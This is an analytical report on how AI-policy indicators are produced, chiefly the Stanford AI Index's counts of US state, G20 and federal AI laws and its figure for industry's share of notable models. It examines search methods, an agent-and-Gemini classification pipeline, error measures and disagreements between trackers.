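# Measuring AI Policy Activity and the Concentration of Frontier AI Development

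## What these indicators measure and who produces them

Several organizations publish regular counts of the artificial intelligence (AI) laws that governments pass and of the companies and countries that build the leading AI models. One of the most widely cited sources is the AI Index, an annual data report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). According to its ninth edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, US states enacted 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. The report also found that industry produced 93 of the 102 notable AI models in 2025.

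The 150 new state AI laws include some that do little to restrict AI companies. Montana's Right to Compute Act, one of the year's prominent state laws, mainly restricts the government. It allows the state to limit people's lawful use of computing resources, including AI tools, only where the state can show a compelling need. Texas passed a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act after legislators had removed most of the duties that the original proposal placed on private companies. The count also combines all fifty states, so no state's residents live under all 150 laws. California enacted 20, Texas 12 and New York 10, while Missouri and Rhode Island had never enacted one.

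The 90% figure compares companies with universities and other bodies, so it doesn't show whether a few firms control AI, though they may. It would be the same if 93 different companies had made one model each. It also covers only a hand-picked set of models, not everything that developers released that year.

### The producers

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford program that revisits the same questions about AI every five years. According to AI100, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed the program after a 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future raised questions too large for one study, and Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014. The people running AI100 soon wanted figures more often than every five years. The result was the AI Index, conceived by the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham. Stanford News' *Stanford-led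 artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* announced the index in 2017 and compared it to GDP and the S&P 500.

That first edition tracked at least 18 measures, including papers, course enrollments, startups, job openings and machine performance on tasks such as speech recognition. The announcement's list does not include legislation, and Shoham conceded that the index was still very centered on the United States. According to AI100's *AI Index* page, the project has since moved from AI100 to HAI, under a steering committee drawn from universities and industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page lists nine editions through 2026, with none for 2020.

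Stanford's staff collect some of the data themselves, for instance by searching the websites of all 50 state legislatures and compiling the witness lists of congressional hearings. For data on AI models, they rely on Epoch AI, a research institute. According to its *Making sense of AI* page, Epoch AI began as a group of volunteers who started collecting information on hundreds of machine learning models in 2021 and founded the institute after their 2022 paper on trends in computing power did well. Its funding comes mostly from grants and donations, with some from contracts with AI companies and governments. Its database has grown to 3,731 models, of which Epoch AI marks 1,128 as notable.

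In 2026, the AI Index worked with Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of government measures that affect the digital economy, to produce a series on national laws in the G20 countries. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, republishes the series with a list of caveats in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). Because the two publications share their data, agreement between them does not independently confirm the figures.

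The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. The database includes strategies, funding programs and advisory bodies as well as laws, so its totals are not comparable with a count of laws alone.

In the United States, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state legislators and their staff, lists AI bills by session, including those that failed. MultiState, a government relations firm, also tracks state AI legislation, and the AI Index adds laws from MultiState's tracker to those it finds in its own search. New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes research on state legislatures' work on technology more broadly.

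### Bills, laws, regulations and orders

A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It becomes law when it completes the legislative process, which in an American state usually means passage by both chambers and the governor's signature. Most bills never become law, so a count of bills measures what legislators proposed and can be many times larger than a count of enacted laws.

A regulation, in the narrow legal sense, is a binding rule that an executive agency issues under powers a statute gives it. One example was the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule for advanced chips and some AI models, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did in early 2025 with Joe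 Biden's main order on AI.

The AI Index counts both agency rules and executive orders as "AI-related regulations". It finds them by searching for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The count for 2025 is 58, and the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of those. These 28 include a deregulatory order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which tells agencies to suspend or rescind earlier actions that hinder the new policy.

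"Regulation" is also used more loosely for all the rules that constrain an industry, and this is usually what people mean when they ask whether a country regulates AI. No single series in the AI Index measures this. For 2025, the same edition reports 11 national laws across the G20, 150 US state laws and 58 federal regulations, and none of these counts is a subset of another. A further series counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, with 102 in 2025, up from 5 in 2017.

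### Notable models, frontier models and concentration

A notable model is one that Epoch AI has selected because it meets at least one of five criteria: an advance on the state of the art, many academic citations, more than a million monthly users, great historical significance, or a development cost above a million dollars. The database's *Inclusion* page sets the threshold for "highly cited" at 5,000 citations, while a short answer on Epoch AI's data page still gives 1,000.

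A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive models of its time. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the database defines it more precisely as a model that ranked in the top 10 by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, on the day of its release. A small model that sets a benchmark record can be notable even if it ranks far below the top 10.

The AI Index does not always distinguish "notable" models from "frontier" ones. Its chapter on research and development credits industry with over 90% of "notable AI models", but the list of takeaways at the front describes the same data as covering "notable frontier models". A model did not have to be in the top 10 to be among the 102 selected.

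Industry's share also differs from concentration, which describes how unevenly output is spread among individual producers. The AI Index lists 102 notable models for 2025, of which OpenAI made 20, Google 14 and Alibaba 11, so three companies account for about 44% of the total. Industry's share and concentration can move in opposite directions. For example, if thirty startups each released a notable model next year, industry's share would rise and concentration would fall.

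Economists use "market power" to mean a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing most of its customers. A count of models doesn't measure this, because it includes no data on prices, customers or revenue. A company with one model that everybody depends on could have far more market power than a company with twenty that few people use. High concentration is often a reason to investigate whether firms have market power, but it doesn't establish that they do.

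### From concept to score

The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out how a researcher gets from an idea to a number. They describe four levels. At the top is the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy". The researcher picks one meaning and states it as an explicit definition, which they call the systematized concept. Next comes an indicator, meaning a procedure for scoring cases. Applying the indicator produces the scores. The two headline figures break down like this:

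| Level | State AI laws | Industry's share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | How much governments legislate on AI | Who builds the leading AI systems |
| Definition | AI-related bills that US states enact | Epoch AI's notable models, sorted by type of developer |
| Indicator | Bills with "artificial intelligence" in the final text, plus laws on MultiState's tracker | Models made by industry alone, as a percentage of the year's notable models |
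| Score for 2025 | 150 | 91.2% |

Producing an indicator involves choices at each step, and even a small one can change the result. Five of the 102 notable models were collaborations between companies and universities, which the AI Index puts in a separate category. If it had counted them as industry models, industry's share would have been 96%.

Disagreements about a measure can concern either the concept or the indicator. A critic who objects that Montana's law shouldn't count as AI regulation, because it protects computing from regulation, is disputing the concept and its definition. The dispute is about the indicator if the critic instead points to a law on automated hiring decisions that never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence". Adcock and Collier want these arguments kept separate. They test a measure by whether its scores fit the definition the researcher chose, and they treat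 disputes about the background concept as important but a separate matter.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings this way of thinking to computer science, applying it to the long dispute over how to define fairness in algorithms. It argues that people who seemed to disagree about formulas were disagreeing about what fairness means, which mathematics could not settle. The same confusion can arise over "regulation" and "concentration".

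Researchers who see odd scores may go back and fix the indicator. This is sensible, but it breaks comparisons over time. The AI Index changed its method for counting national laws in 2026, and Stanford HAI warns that the new figures may not match those in the 2025 edition.

### Validity and reliability

Any measure can be judged on its reliability ("can it be repeated?") and its validity ("is it right?"). Jacobs and Wallach quote this shorthand from earlier work in political science.

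Their simplest example of reliability is a person's height. If an adult's measured height changes by several inches from one day to the next, something is wrong with the procedure; perhaps the person wore shoes on some days. Each measurement is the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

The average of many height measurements approaches the true height only if the errors scatter evenly around zero. If someone wears the same thick-soled shoes every time, their measurements will be consistent but too high.

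Jacobs and Wallach illustrate validity with the use of income to measure socioeconomic status. Income is part of status and works tolerably well at the extremes, where it ranks a chief executive above a barista. But it misses wealth, education and occupation, so an artist with a large fortune and hardly any earnings gets a low score every year. Perfect income records would not help, because the problem is the link between the indicator and the concept.

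Scholars disagree on how validity and reliability relate. Adcock and Collier report that some treat validity as freedom from systematic error only, so that noisy scores can still be valid on average, while others refuse to call a measure valid if it contains much random error. They adopt the first definition. It also suits counts of laws and models, because noise calls for more careful or repeated counting, while bias calls for a different indicator. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the distinction between validity and reliability to language models that serve as judges. Digital Policy Alert uses a language model for a similar task, deciding whether a document is AI legislation.

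Two versions of the AI Index's chapter on AI models provide an unintended test of the index's reliability. The original, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used a copy of Epoch AI's database from February 12, 2026, and the current version uses a copy from April 22. Both describe 2025, which had already ended when the first copy was made.

| Notable models of 2025 | February copy | April copy |
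|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 102 |
| From industry | 87 (91.6%) | 93 (91.2%) |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |

Industry's share and the ratio of American to Chinese models, about 1.7 to 1, barely changed, but the counts were much less stable. The American count rose by nine while the total rose by only seven, so besides adding models late, Epoch AI must have changed the recorded country of some models or removed some from the set. Not all of these changes correct errors, because a model can become notable months after its release as it gains citations and users.

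Both versions of the chapter state that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but the data changed enough in ten weeks to put that trend in doubt. In the February data, the chart of how developers released their models shows 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, which fits the claim. In the April data, it shows 98 and 102. The chart may leave out models with no release type on record, so the full 2024 total could be higher and the claim could still be right, but readers can no longer confirm it from the chart.

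## How AI laws are found and counted

Anyone counting AI laws has to decide where to look, which documents qualify, what makes a law "about" AI, and when two texts count as one law. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, staff searched the full text of bills on the official legislative websites of 116 areas for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They kept bills passed by a national legislature and approved by a president or monarch between 2016 and 2024. For the 2026 edition's count of national laws, an automated pipeline replaced most of this manual searching.

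### What to count

The 2025 edition covered 116 areas, made up of Hong Kong, Macao and 114 "countries", a list that includes Guam, Greenland and the Isle of Man. Such broad coverage includes legislatures that few people watch. By this count, Portugal and Belgium, neither of which belongs to the G20 in its own right, each passed five AI-related laws in 2024, more than the United States. But the method depends on more than a hundred websites staying usable, and the 2025 edition covered fewer countries than earlier ones because staff had trouble accessing some legislative databases. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 countries, which is easier to do carefully but leaves out most of the world's legislatures.

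Neither edition counts European Union laws. The 2025 rules cover only national laws, and the 2026 charts show only countries. The counts therefore leave out the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, but include Italy's 2025 law, which was written to align with the Act.

Both editions count enacted laws and leave out proposals, regulations and strategies. Enactment is a fairly clear threshold, and most countries keep an official record of it, but governments also regulate by other means. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists China's mandatory rules for labeling AI-generated content, which regulators issued in March 2025, among the year's major policy events. A count restricted to acts of a legislature would exclude them. The restriction is also hard to apply consistently. The 2025 edition's sample of AI laws includes a Belgian royal decree setting up an AI committee, although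 royal decrees come from the government, not parliament.

Searching for the single phrase "artificial intelligence" has one great advantage, that anybody can repeat the search. But it finds laws that deal with AI only in passing, such as a 2024 Massachusetts act that put $1.26 billion into the state's information technology, of which $25 million (2%) was for AI and machine learning. It also misses laws on subjects such as facial recognition that never use the phrase.

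A longer list of search terms finds more laws but also more irrelevant ones, which then need filtering. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used several dozen terms, from "automated decision system" to "chat bot". They left out the bare abbreviation "AI", partly because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian, "AI/AN" stands for American Indian and Alaska Native, and some bills label their items AA, AB and so on. They included any bill that contained "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision" even once. A bill with only the other terms needed at least four matches, or enough matches relative to its length. This rule excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once.

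The study still counted some bills that seem to have little to do with AI. One of its examples of a bill on AI and education is a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning a state agricultural contest. Several of its examples on AI and health are Virginia bills about ordinary hospital matters, including one that requires a physician on duty in every emergency department. The Virginia bills were probably included because a bill amending a statute often reprints the whole section, and Virginia's section on hospitals already mentions AI assistants. A search for the phrase alone can pick up bills in the same way.

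Both editions of the AI Index count a bill as one law however much AI policy it contains. The National Defense Authorization Act, an annual US defense law, can absorb several AI bills that were first introduced separately, but it still adds only one law to the count. Stanford HAI acknowledges in both editions that this can understate activity. Counting provisions instead would help, but people would often disagree about where one provision ends and the next begins. Pham and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping about 89 bills with "budget", "fiscal" or "appropriation" in the title, because such bills cover too many subjects.

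In the 2025 edition, staff dropped laws from the count if legislatures had since repealed them. Where legislators added AI to an existing law, staff used the year of the addition. A French law of October 2021 on access to cultural works online therefore counts toward 2024, when an amendment authorized the media regulator to use AI. This seems right, since the AI provision did not exist in 2021. Dropping repealed laws would suit a count of laws in force, but it is harder to defend in a series about legislative activity. If a country passed an AI law in 2019 and repealed it in 2024, its figure for 2019 would fall by one, even though its legislature did pass the law that year. Stanford HAI's description of the 2026 method gives no rule for either case.

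Finally, a law has several dates, including when it passes and when companies must comply. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, and in 2025 legislators pushed key compliance dates back to mid-2026. The AI Index counts laws by the year they pass, so it counts Colorado's in 2024, long before companies had to comply with its main duties. The date of passage is better for tracking what legislators do, and it stays the same if compliance is later postponed.

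### The 2026 pipeline

Digital Policy Alert, the tracker that supplied the national series for the 2026 edition, finds laws in four automated stages. Stanford HAI describes these stages in the report's appendix.

In the first stage, an AI agent uses a web browser to visit a fixed list of legislative websites. On each site it runs a fixed set of searches in the local language, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", and saves the address of every page that seems to contain legislation. It gets through result pages, cookie notices and CAPTCHAs without human help. Later stages can't recover a law that this one misses. That can happen because the law's website isn't on the list, the site's search engine works badly, the agent gets stuck, or the text contains none of the search terms.

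In the second stage, Google's language model Gemini reads the full text of each page and assesses whether it is AI-relevant legislation and what type of document it is, such as primary legislation, a secondary regulation, a strategy or an executive order. The pipeline discards everything below a relevance threshold, but Stanford HAI doesn't state the threshold or the version of Gemini. With search terms as broad as "algorithm", many of the pages will have little to do with AI, so the count depends heavily on this step. Gemini can include a law that mentions an algorithm once, or exclude one that matters. The document type matters as much as the relevance, because misclassifying a ministerial decree as a statute can add one to the count.

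Documents that pass go through a second, more detailed analysis. The model records which AI systems and sectors the law covers, its policy objectives, the responsible agencies, its number and title, and whether it is enacted, proposed or under review. The numbers and titles are used to remove duplicates. This step can count a law twice if it has one number as a bill and another as an act, or merge two laws with nearly the same title. A mistake in the status field can also cause a pending bill to be counted as an enacted law.

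In the last automated stage, the model copies the passages that support its classifications. Language models sometimes alter or invent quotations, but these errors are the easiest to catch because the pipeline stores the full text of every document that passed the second stage, and a text search shows whether a passage is there. A human reader has to check whether a genuine quotation supports its label.

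AI Index staff then review the results by hand "to verify all inclusions". Stanford HAI describes no matching check of exclusions. If the reviewers are careful, nearly every law in the count will belong there, but they cannot notice a law that the agent never found or that Gemini rejected. A later audit would also be difficult, because the pipeline records the address of every page visited and the verdict on it but saves the full text only of pages that passed. An auditor would have to download the rejected pages again, and they may have changed since the original search.

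### Measuring the errors

The standard way to measure such errors is to have experts label a sample of documents by hand, without seeing the machine's verdicts, and compare the two. Suppose they label 50 documents, with this invented result:

| | Experts: AI law | Experts: not an AI law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline includes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Pipeline rejects | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

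Precision is the share of the pipeline's inclusions that are correct. Recall is the share of the true AI laws that the pipeline includes.

precision = correct inclusions / all inclusions = 9 / 10 = 90%

recall = correct inclusions / all true AI laws = 9 / 12 = 75%

If staff review the ten inclusions and remove the wrong one, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 75%, but the count falls from 10 to 9. This is further from the true total of 12 because the false match had offset one of the missed laws.

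If both figures are known, a total can be corrected:

true number ≈ count × precision / recall

The 2026 edition counts 11 national laws for 2025. If all 11 qualified and recall were 80%, the true number would be about 14. Stanford HAI does not report precision or recall for its counts of laws in either edition, so it is unclear whether 80% is realistic.

A method that misses a quarter of the laws every year will still get the growth rate right, because its recall is constant. But recall may well have changed over time. Governments may have put older laws online less completely, and older laws may use terms like "automated processing" instead of "artificial intelligence". If so, some of the measured growth comes from laws becoming easier to find.

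In practice, a random sample of 50 would contain far fewer than 12 AI laws, because irrelevant documents greatly outnumber relevant ones. Checking every accepted document and a random sample of the rejected ones is more efficient. Say the pipeline accepts 100 documents, all correctly, and rejects 3,000. Experts read 300 of the rejected ones and find three AI laws. Even this 1% error rate implies 30 missed laws among the 3,000 rejected documents, so recall is only 100 / 130, or 77%. Because this estimate is based on only three laws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 6 missed laws to about 87, and recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

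Even a large sample of rejections would contain none of the laws the agent never reached. To estimate how many there are, researchers need to check how many laws the pipeline found from a list compiled another way, for instance by asking lawyers in each country.

The experts' labels need testing as well, because people disagree about what counts as AI-relevant. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares two coders and discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

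kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the table above came from two people, one in the rows and one in the columns, they would agree on 9 + 37 = 46 of the 50 documents, or 0.92. The row coder says yes to 20% of documents and the column coder to 24%, so by chance both would say yes 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048 of the time and both would say no 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.608 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.656, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.77. Correcting for chance matters because most documents are not AI laws. A coder who rejected all 50 without reading them would still agree with the column coder 76% of the time, but would have a kappa of zero. Stanford HAI reports no kappa for its counts of laws either.

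### US state laws

For the states, the 2026 edition keeps the older method of searching legislatures' websites for "artificial intelligence". The phrase must appear in the final version, so a bill whose section on AI was removed before then doesn't count.

Stanford HAI contradicts itself about whether it counts laws that don't contain the phrase. In a footnote to the policy chapter, it writes that it counts only bills whose enacted text contains the phrase, and warns that this probably captures only part of state AI policy. In the appendix, it writes that it also included AI-related laws from MultiState's tracker, even if they did not contain the phrase. The 2025 edition's appendix has the same passage about MultiState, so the footnote may be careless, or Stanford HAI may have stopped adding these laws and left the old passage in place.

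An outsider checking the figure of 150 laws for 2025 can repeat the phrase search, but repeating the additions from MultiState would take a copy of its tracker as it stood when Stanford's staff used it. The additions depend on MultiState's judgment of what is AI-related, and they could distort the trend if MultiState covers recent sessions more thoroughly than older ones. A list of the 150 laws that marked the ones from MultiState would let outsiders check the count.

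### Parliamentary mentions and federal regulations

The 2025 edition also measured how often legislators talk about AI. Staff searched the minutes of parliaments in 75 areas for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted each session at most once, so a day's debate on AI has the same weight as a passing remark. This stops a few long debates from dominating the figures, but it favors parliaments that meet often. Spain came first in 2024 with 314 mentions. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and doesn't publish full proceedings, so staff searched only the premier's annual work report, which limits China to one mention a year. Dividing the mentions by the number of sessions would make the countries easier to compare. The 2026 edition doesn't include these counts.

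To count regulations, staff search the Federal Register for the same phrase. The Register also contains proposed rules and routine notices, and Stanford HAI doesn't explain how staff sort the results. The examples in the 2025 edition suggest a broad definition of "regulation". One is an interpretive rule in which the Federal Election Commission reaffirms that existing election law is "technology neutral", without addressing AI misuse specifically. Another is a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular on how the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when employers use algorithmic scores. Agencies can issue a regulation jointly, so the figures for individual agencies don't add up to the total.

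### Recording what the laws contain

A total count of AI laws gives a ban and a study committee the same weight, so some projects record what each text contains. The ACLU and Brown study illustrates the work this involves.

Pham and colleagues took bills introduced in Congress and the state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 from Open States, a legislation database operated by the bill-tracking platform Plural Policy. Their keyword rules left 1,804 bills, 240 of them federal and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C. They excluded more than 20 bills from Puerto Rico because their tools couldn't handle Spanish. Most of these bills never became law, so the total isn't comparable with the AI Index's 150.

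Long bills often mention AI in only a section or two. For the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words, the researchers therefore kept the opening and the passages around each keyword, on average 23% of the text. They then applied topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how strongly each document belongs to each group. It produced 12 topics. A bill could belong to several, and counted under any topic to which the model assigned it with a probability of at least 25%. The researchers set aside 45 bills that reached this level for no topic, and merged the 12 topics by hand into seven clusters:

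| Cluster | Bills |
|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 |
| AI task forces | 531 |
| AI and education | 335 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 |
| AI and health | 189 |
| AI and law enforcement | 144 |
| Social media safety | 106 |

The consumer protection cluster contains the bills that would require developers and users of high-risk systems to carry out audits, assess impacts or notify people. Only about 18% of the bills fall into it, while roughly 30% concern task forces, a difference that a simple total doesn't show.

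However, the figures depend on accurate sorting. The model found a topic for 97.5% of the bills, but that percentage doesn't measure accuracy. For example, it labeled the Texas resolution about the agricultural contest "education", which is a reasonable description, but the resolution should not have been treated as a bill about AI.

Another part of the study can be checked, on a small scale, against journalists' work. The researchers compared all 1,804 bills with three model bills, templates that organizations write for legislators to adapt. They flagged a bill if at least ten sentences of the template closely matched its text. One template reportedly came from the human resources company Workday, and journalists at The Record had already linked it to six state bills. The automated method flagged all of these except one from Connecticut, along with an Oklahoma bill the journalists hadn't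 named. The Connecticut result may be a miss, or the journalists may have used a looser standard of similarity. Six bills are too few to calculate a useful recall, but an independent list like this one can reveal possible misses.

Copying also affects the totals. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026) reports that a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law was the basis for the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and shares substantial language with 11 other bills. A tracker would count these as 12 bills, although much of their text is the same. That count is reasonable for measuring how many legislatures are considering an idea, but it overstates the number of different ideas.

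Brown's Center for Tech Responsibility runs a wider project, now called AISLE, that maps AI legislation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which collects laws, regulations and other governance documents and tags them by theme, such as the risks they address and the strategies they use. Tagging takes far more work per document than a keyword search, and coders can disagree about each tag.

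Digital Policy Alert's pipeline already extracts similar information for the G20 laws, including sectors, objectives, responsible agencies and supporting quotations. The 2026 policy chapter gives only the totals and short descriptions of four laws. With the full records, readers interested only in binding duties on companies could exclude laws that promote AI research. Outsiders could also start to measure the pipeline's errors.

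## Testing whether counts of AI laws are consistent

Stanford HAI publishes no error rates for its counts of AI laws, but outsiders can test how reliable the counts are using only published totals. They can compare two editions of the AI Index, which amounts to measuring the same thing twice. They can also compare the AI Index with other organizations' trackers, much as one would compare two coders.

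### National laws in two editions

The 2025 edition charts the 15 countries and territories that passed the most AI laws from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition charts the G20 countries and adds a year. Nine countries appear in both charts:

| Country | Laws, 2025 edition (2016–24) | Laws, 2026 edition (2016–25) | Rank, 2025 edition | Rank, 2026 edition | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
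| United States | 27 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 30.25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.25 |
| France | 9 | 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| China | 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 | 8 | 3.5 | 20.25 |
| Total | 101 | 88 | | | 61.5 |

A cumulative total shouldn't fall when a year is added, but five of the nine totals do. Repeals could explain a small drop, because staff removed repealed laws from the older count, but Russia would have had to repeal at least 15 of its 20 laws to account for its drop. Russia's annual figures also conflict. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reports that Russia passed seven AI laws in 2024 alone, more than any other country, but in the 2026 edition it reports only five over a decade.

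The two methods disagree by more than these totals suggest, because the newer totals include laws from 2025. Stanford HAI counts 11 such laws across the G20, and at least two of them, the US Take It Down Act and Italy's AI law, are from these nine countries. The new method therefore finds between 77 and 86 laws for the nine countries up to 2024, compared with 101 under the old one. France's totals of 9 and 10 are close, but the charts don't show whether they are mostly the same laws.

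A rank correlation shows how far the editions agree on the order of the countries. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Countries with equal counts share the average of the ranks they occupy, which is why Italy and the United Kingdom are both 4.5 in the older edition. The usual shortcut, for n countries, is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 61.5 / (9 × 80) ≈ 0.49

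The shortcut is slightly inaccurate when there are ties. The ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.47. Two unrelated rankings of nine countries would agree at least this well about one time in ten. Russia and Japan account for 82% of the total squared difference in ranks, and without Russia the correlation rises to 0.70.

This is a harsh test because it includes only countries active enough to appear in the older chart. The other ten G20 countries each had at most three laws in the 2025 edition, if it covered them all, and each has at most three in the 2026 edition. Treating those ten as tied for last in the older ranking gives a correlation of about 0.83 across all 19 countries. So broadly the same countries legislate often about AI in both editions, and broadly the same ones hardly do, but the order among the active countries differs. For example, "Russia passes more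 AI laws than Japan" is true in one edition and false in the other.

Stanford HAI warns that its method changed but doesn't say which part of the change affected which country's count. The broader search terms should find more laws, which could explain part of Japan's rise. The language model's filtering should lower the count and might explain Russia's fall, or the browsing agent may have had trouble with Russian websites. The text of the 2026 chapter also lists Russia among the countries that passed "very few, if any" AI-specific laws, although the chart shows it with as many as Germany.

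The 2025 edition carried a similar warning because staff had dropped some countries. A series built by copying a figure from each year's report therefore has at least two breaks.

The headline totals in the 2025 and 2026 editions are not directly comparable. The 2025 edition reports 40 laws in 2024 and the 2026 edition reports 11 in 2025, an apparent fall of almost three quarters. But the 40 came from 116 countries and territories and the 11 from the G20. Restricting the 2024 figure to the G20 isn't enough to make the totals comparable. The 2025 edition's chart for 2024 shows at least 19 laws in G20 countries, so the apparent fall would still be at least 42%, and the change of method could account for all of it.

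### State laws in two editions

The count of US state laws is much more consistent. Both editions include a map with each state's total since 2016. These totals add up to 265 in the older edition and 416 in the newer one, a rise of 151, compared with the 150 laws reported for 2025. No state's total falls. California's rises from 42 to 62, Texas's from 5 to 17 and New York's from 8 to 18, and these increases match the 20, 12 and 10 laws that Stanford HAI reports for those states in 2025. The extra law may be an older one that staff found late.

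Staff kept the old method for the states, which helps keep the counts consistent. They may also have carried the old list forward and searched only for new laws. If so, the match is evidence of careful record-keeping, but it doesn't show that a fresh search of all ten years would find the same 416 laws.

The AI Index's maps also cast doubt on the trend, because all of the growth in 2025 came from four states that had held no regular session in 2024. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that the legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. Between the two maps, their totals rise by 8, 2, 9 and 12, or 31 laws altogether, but the national count rose by only 19, from 131 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. The other 46 states therefore passed about 120 AI laws in 2025, about 8% fewer than in 2024.

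Some other states, including North Carolina and Oregon, hold shorter sessions in even-numbered years, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). This should have reduced the number of laws passed in 2024, which makes the fall among the 46 states more surprising. Comparing 2025 with 2023 is safer because all 50 legislatures met in both years. The AI Index counts 49 laws for 2023, so the number tripled in two years, an average growth of 75% a year.

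### State laws in different trackers

New York University (NYU) counts state technology laws each year, and Babwah Brennen and colleagues counted 159 AI laws in 2025. For 2024, NYU's summary gives only "more than 100", but LexisNexis' *States Enact Slew of Tech Legislation in 2024* (2024) gives the exact figure from NYU's report, 107. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 144 laws for 2025 and 99 for 2024.

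| Tracker | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | 131 | 150 | 15% |
| NYU | 107 | 159 | 49% |
| MultiState | 99 | 144 | 45% |

The trackers' counts for 2025 are close, with the highest only 10% above the lowest, but their growth rates differ by a factor of three. Most of the disagreement comes from 2024, when the highest count was 32% above the lowest. If the AI Index had started from NYU's 2024 count of 107, its growth would have been 40%. The close agreement in 2025 may be partly due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the trackers are interchangeable.

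The counts may even differ on whether the 46 states that met in both years passed more or fewer laws in 2025. The AI Index shows fewer. MultiState's figures would show the same only if the other four states had passed more than 45 laws, and NYU's only if they had passed more than 52. This seems unlikely, because the AI Index counts only 31 laws in those four states.

Similar totals can also come from different lists. NYU's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 46 states enacted AI laws in 2025. The maps in Stanford's AI Index show totals rising in only 41 states. NYU must therefore have found AI laws in at least five states where Stanford's staff added none.

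The inclusion rules explain at least part of this. The AI Index's phrase search can pick up laws on other subjects, and one of its examples for 2024 is a New York act that makes social media companies disclose their terms of service. NYU sorts laws by topic and has a separate category for content moderation, where such an act might fit better. NYU also counts data center laws separately, with 37 in 2025. Adding them to the AI laws would bring NYU's total to 196, 31% more than the AI Index's. Whether the AI Index counts a data center law depends mainly on whether the law mentions AI.

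MultiState bases its definition of an AI law on its clients' interests. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes a broad definition that covers autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and budget items for AI investment or education. Of the 144 laws it counts for 2025, 67 are about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The AI Index's search misses any deepfake law that uses only other terms, such as "digitally altered" images.

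Many new laws on deepfakes or driverless cars could therefore raise MultiState's count much more than the AI Index's, while many new laws that mention AI only in passing would raise the AI Index's count more. One tracker could then show growth of 45% and the other 15%, even if neither count contained errors. Checking whether this happened would require matching the two trackers' lists law by law for both years.

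The AI Index apparently borrows from MultiState's tracker, so the two counts aren't fully independent. Stanford's staff probably added only some of MultiState's laws. If they had added all of them, the AI Index would contain 32 laws in 2024 that MultiState left out, but only six in 2025. It's hard to see why laws that mention AI but fall outside MultiState's broad definition would become so much rarer in a year.

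Counts also depend on how laws are dated. MultiState counts by legislative session, so its 2025 list includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024. It had counted 136 laws by November 21, 2025, and late signings brought the total to 144. It also counts New York's companion bills, which are matching bills in the two chambers, as two bills when introduced but one law once enacted, which slightly understates the share of bills that pass.

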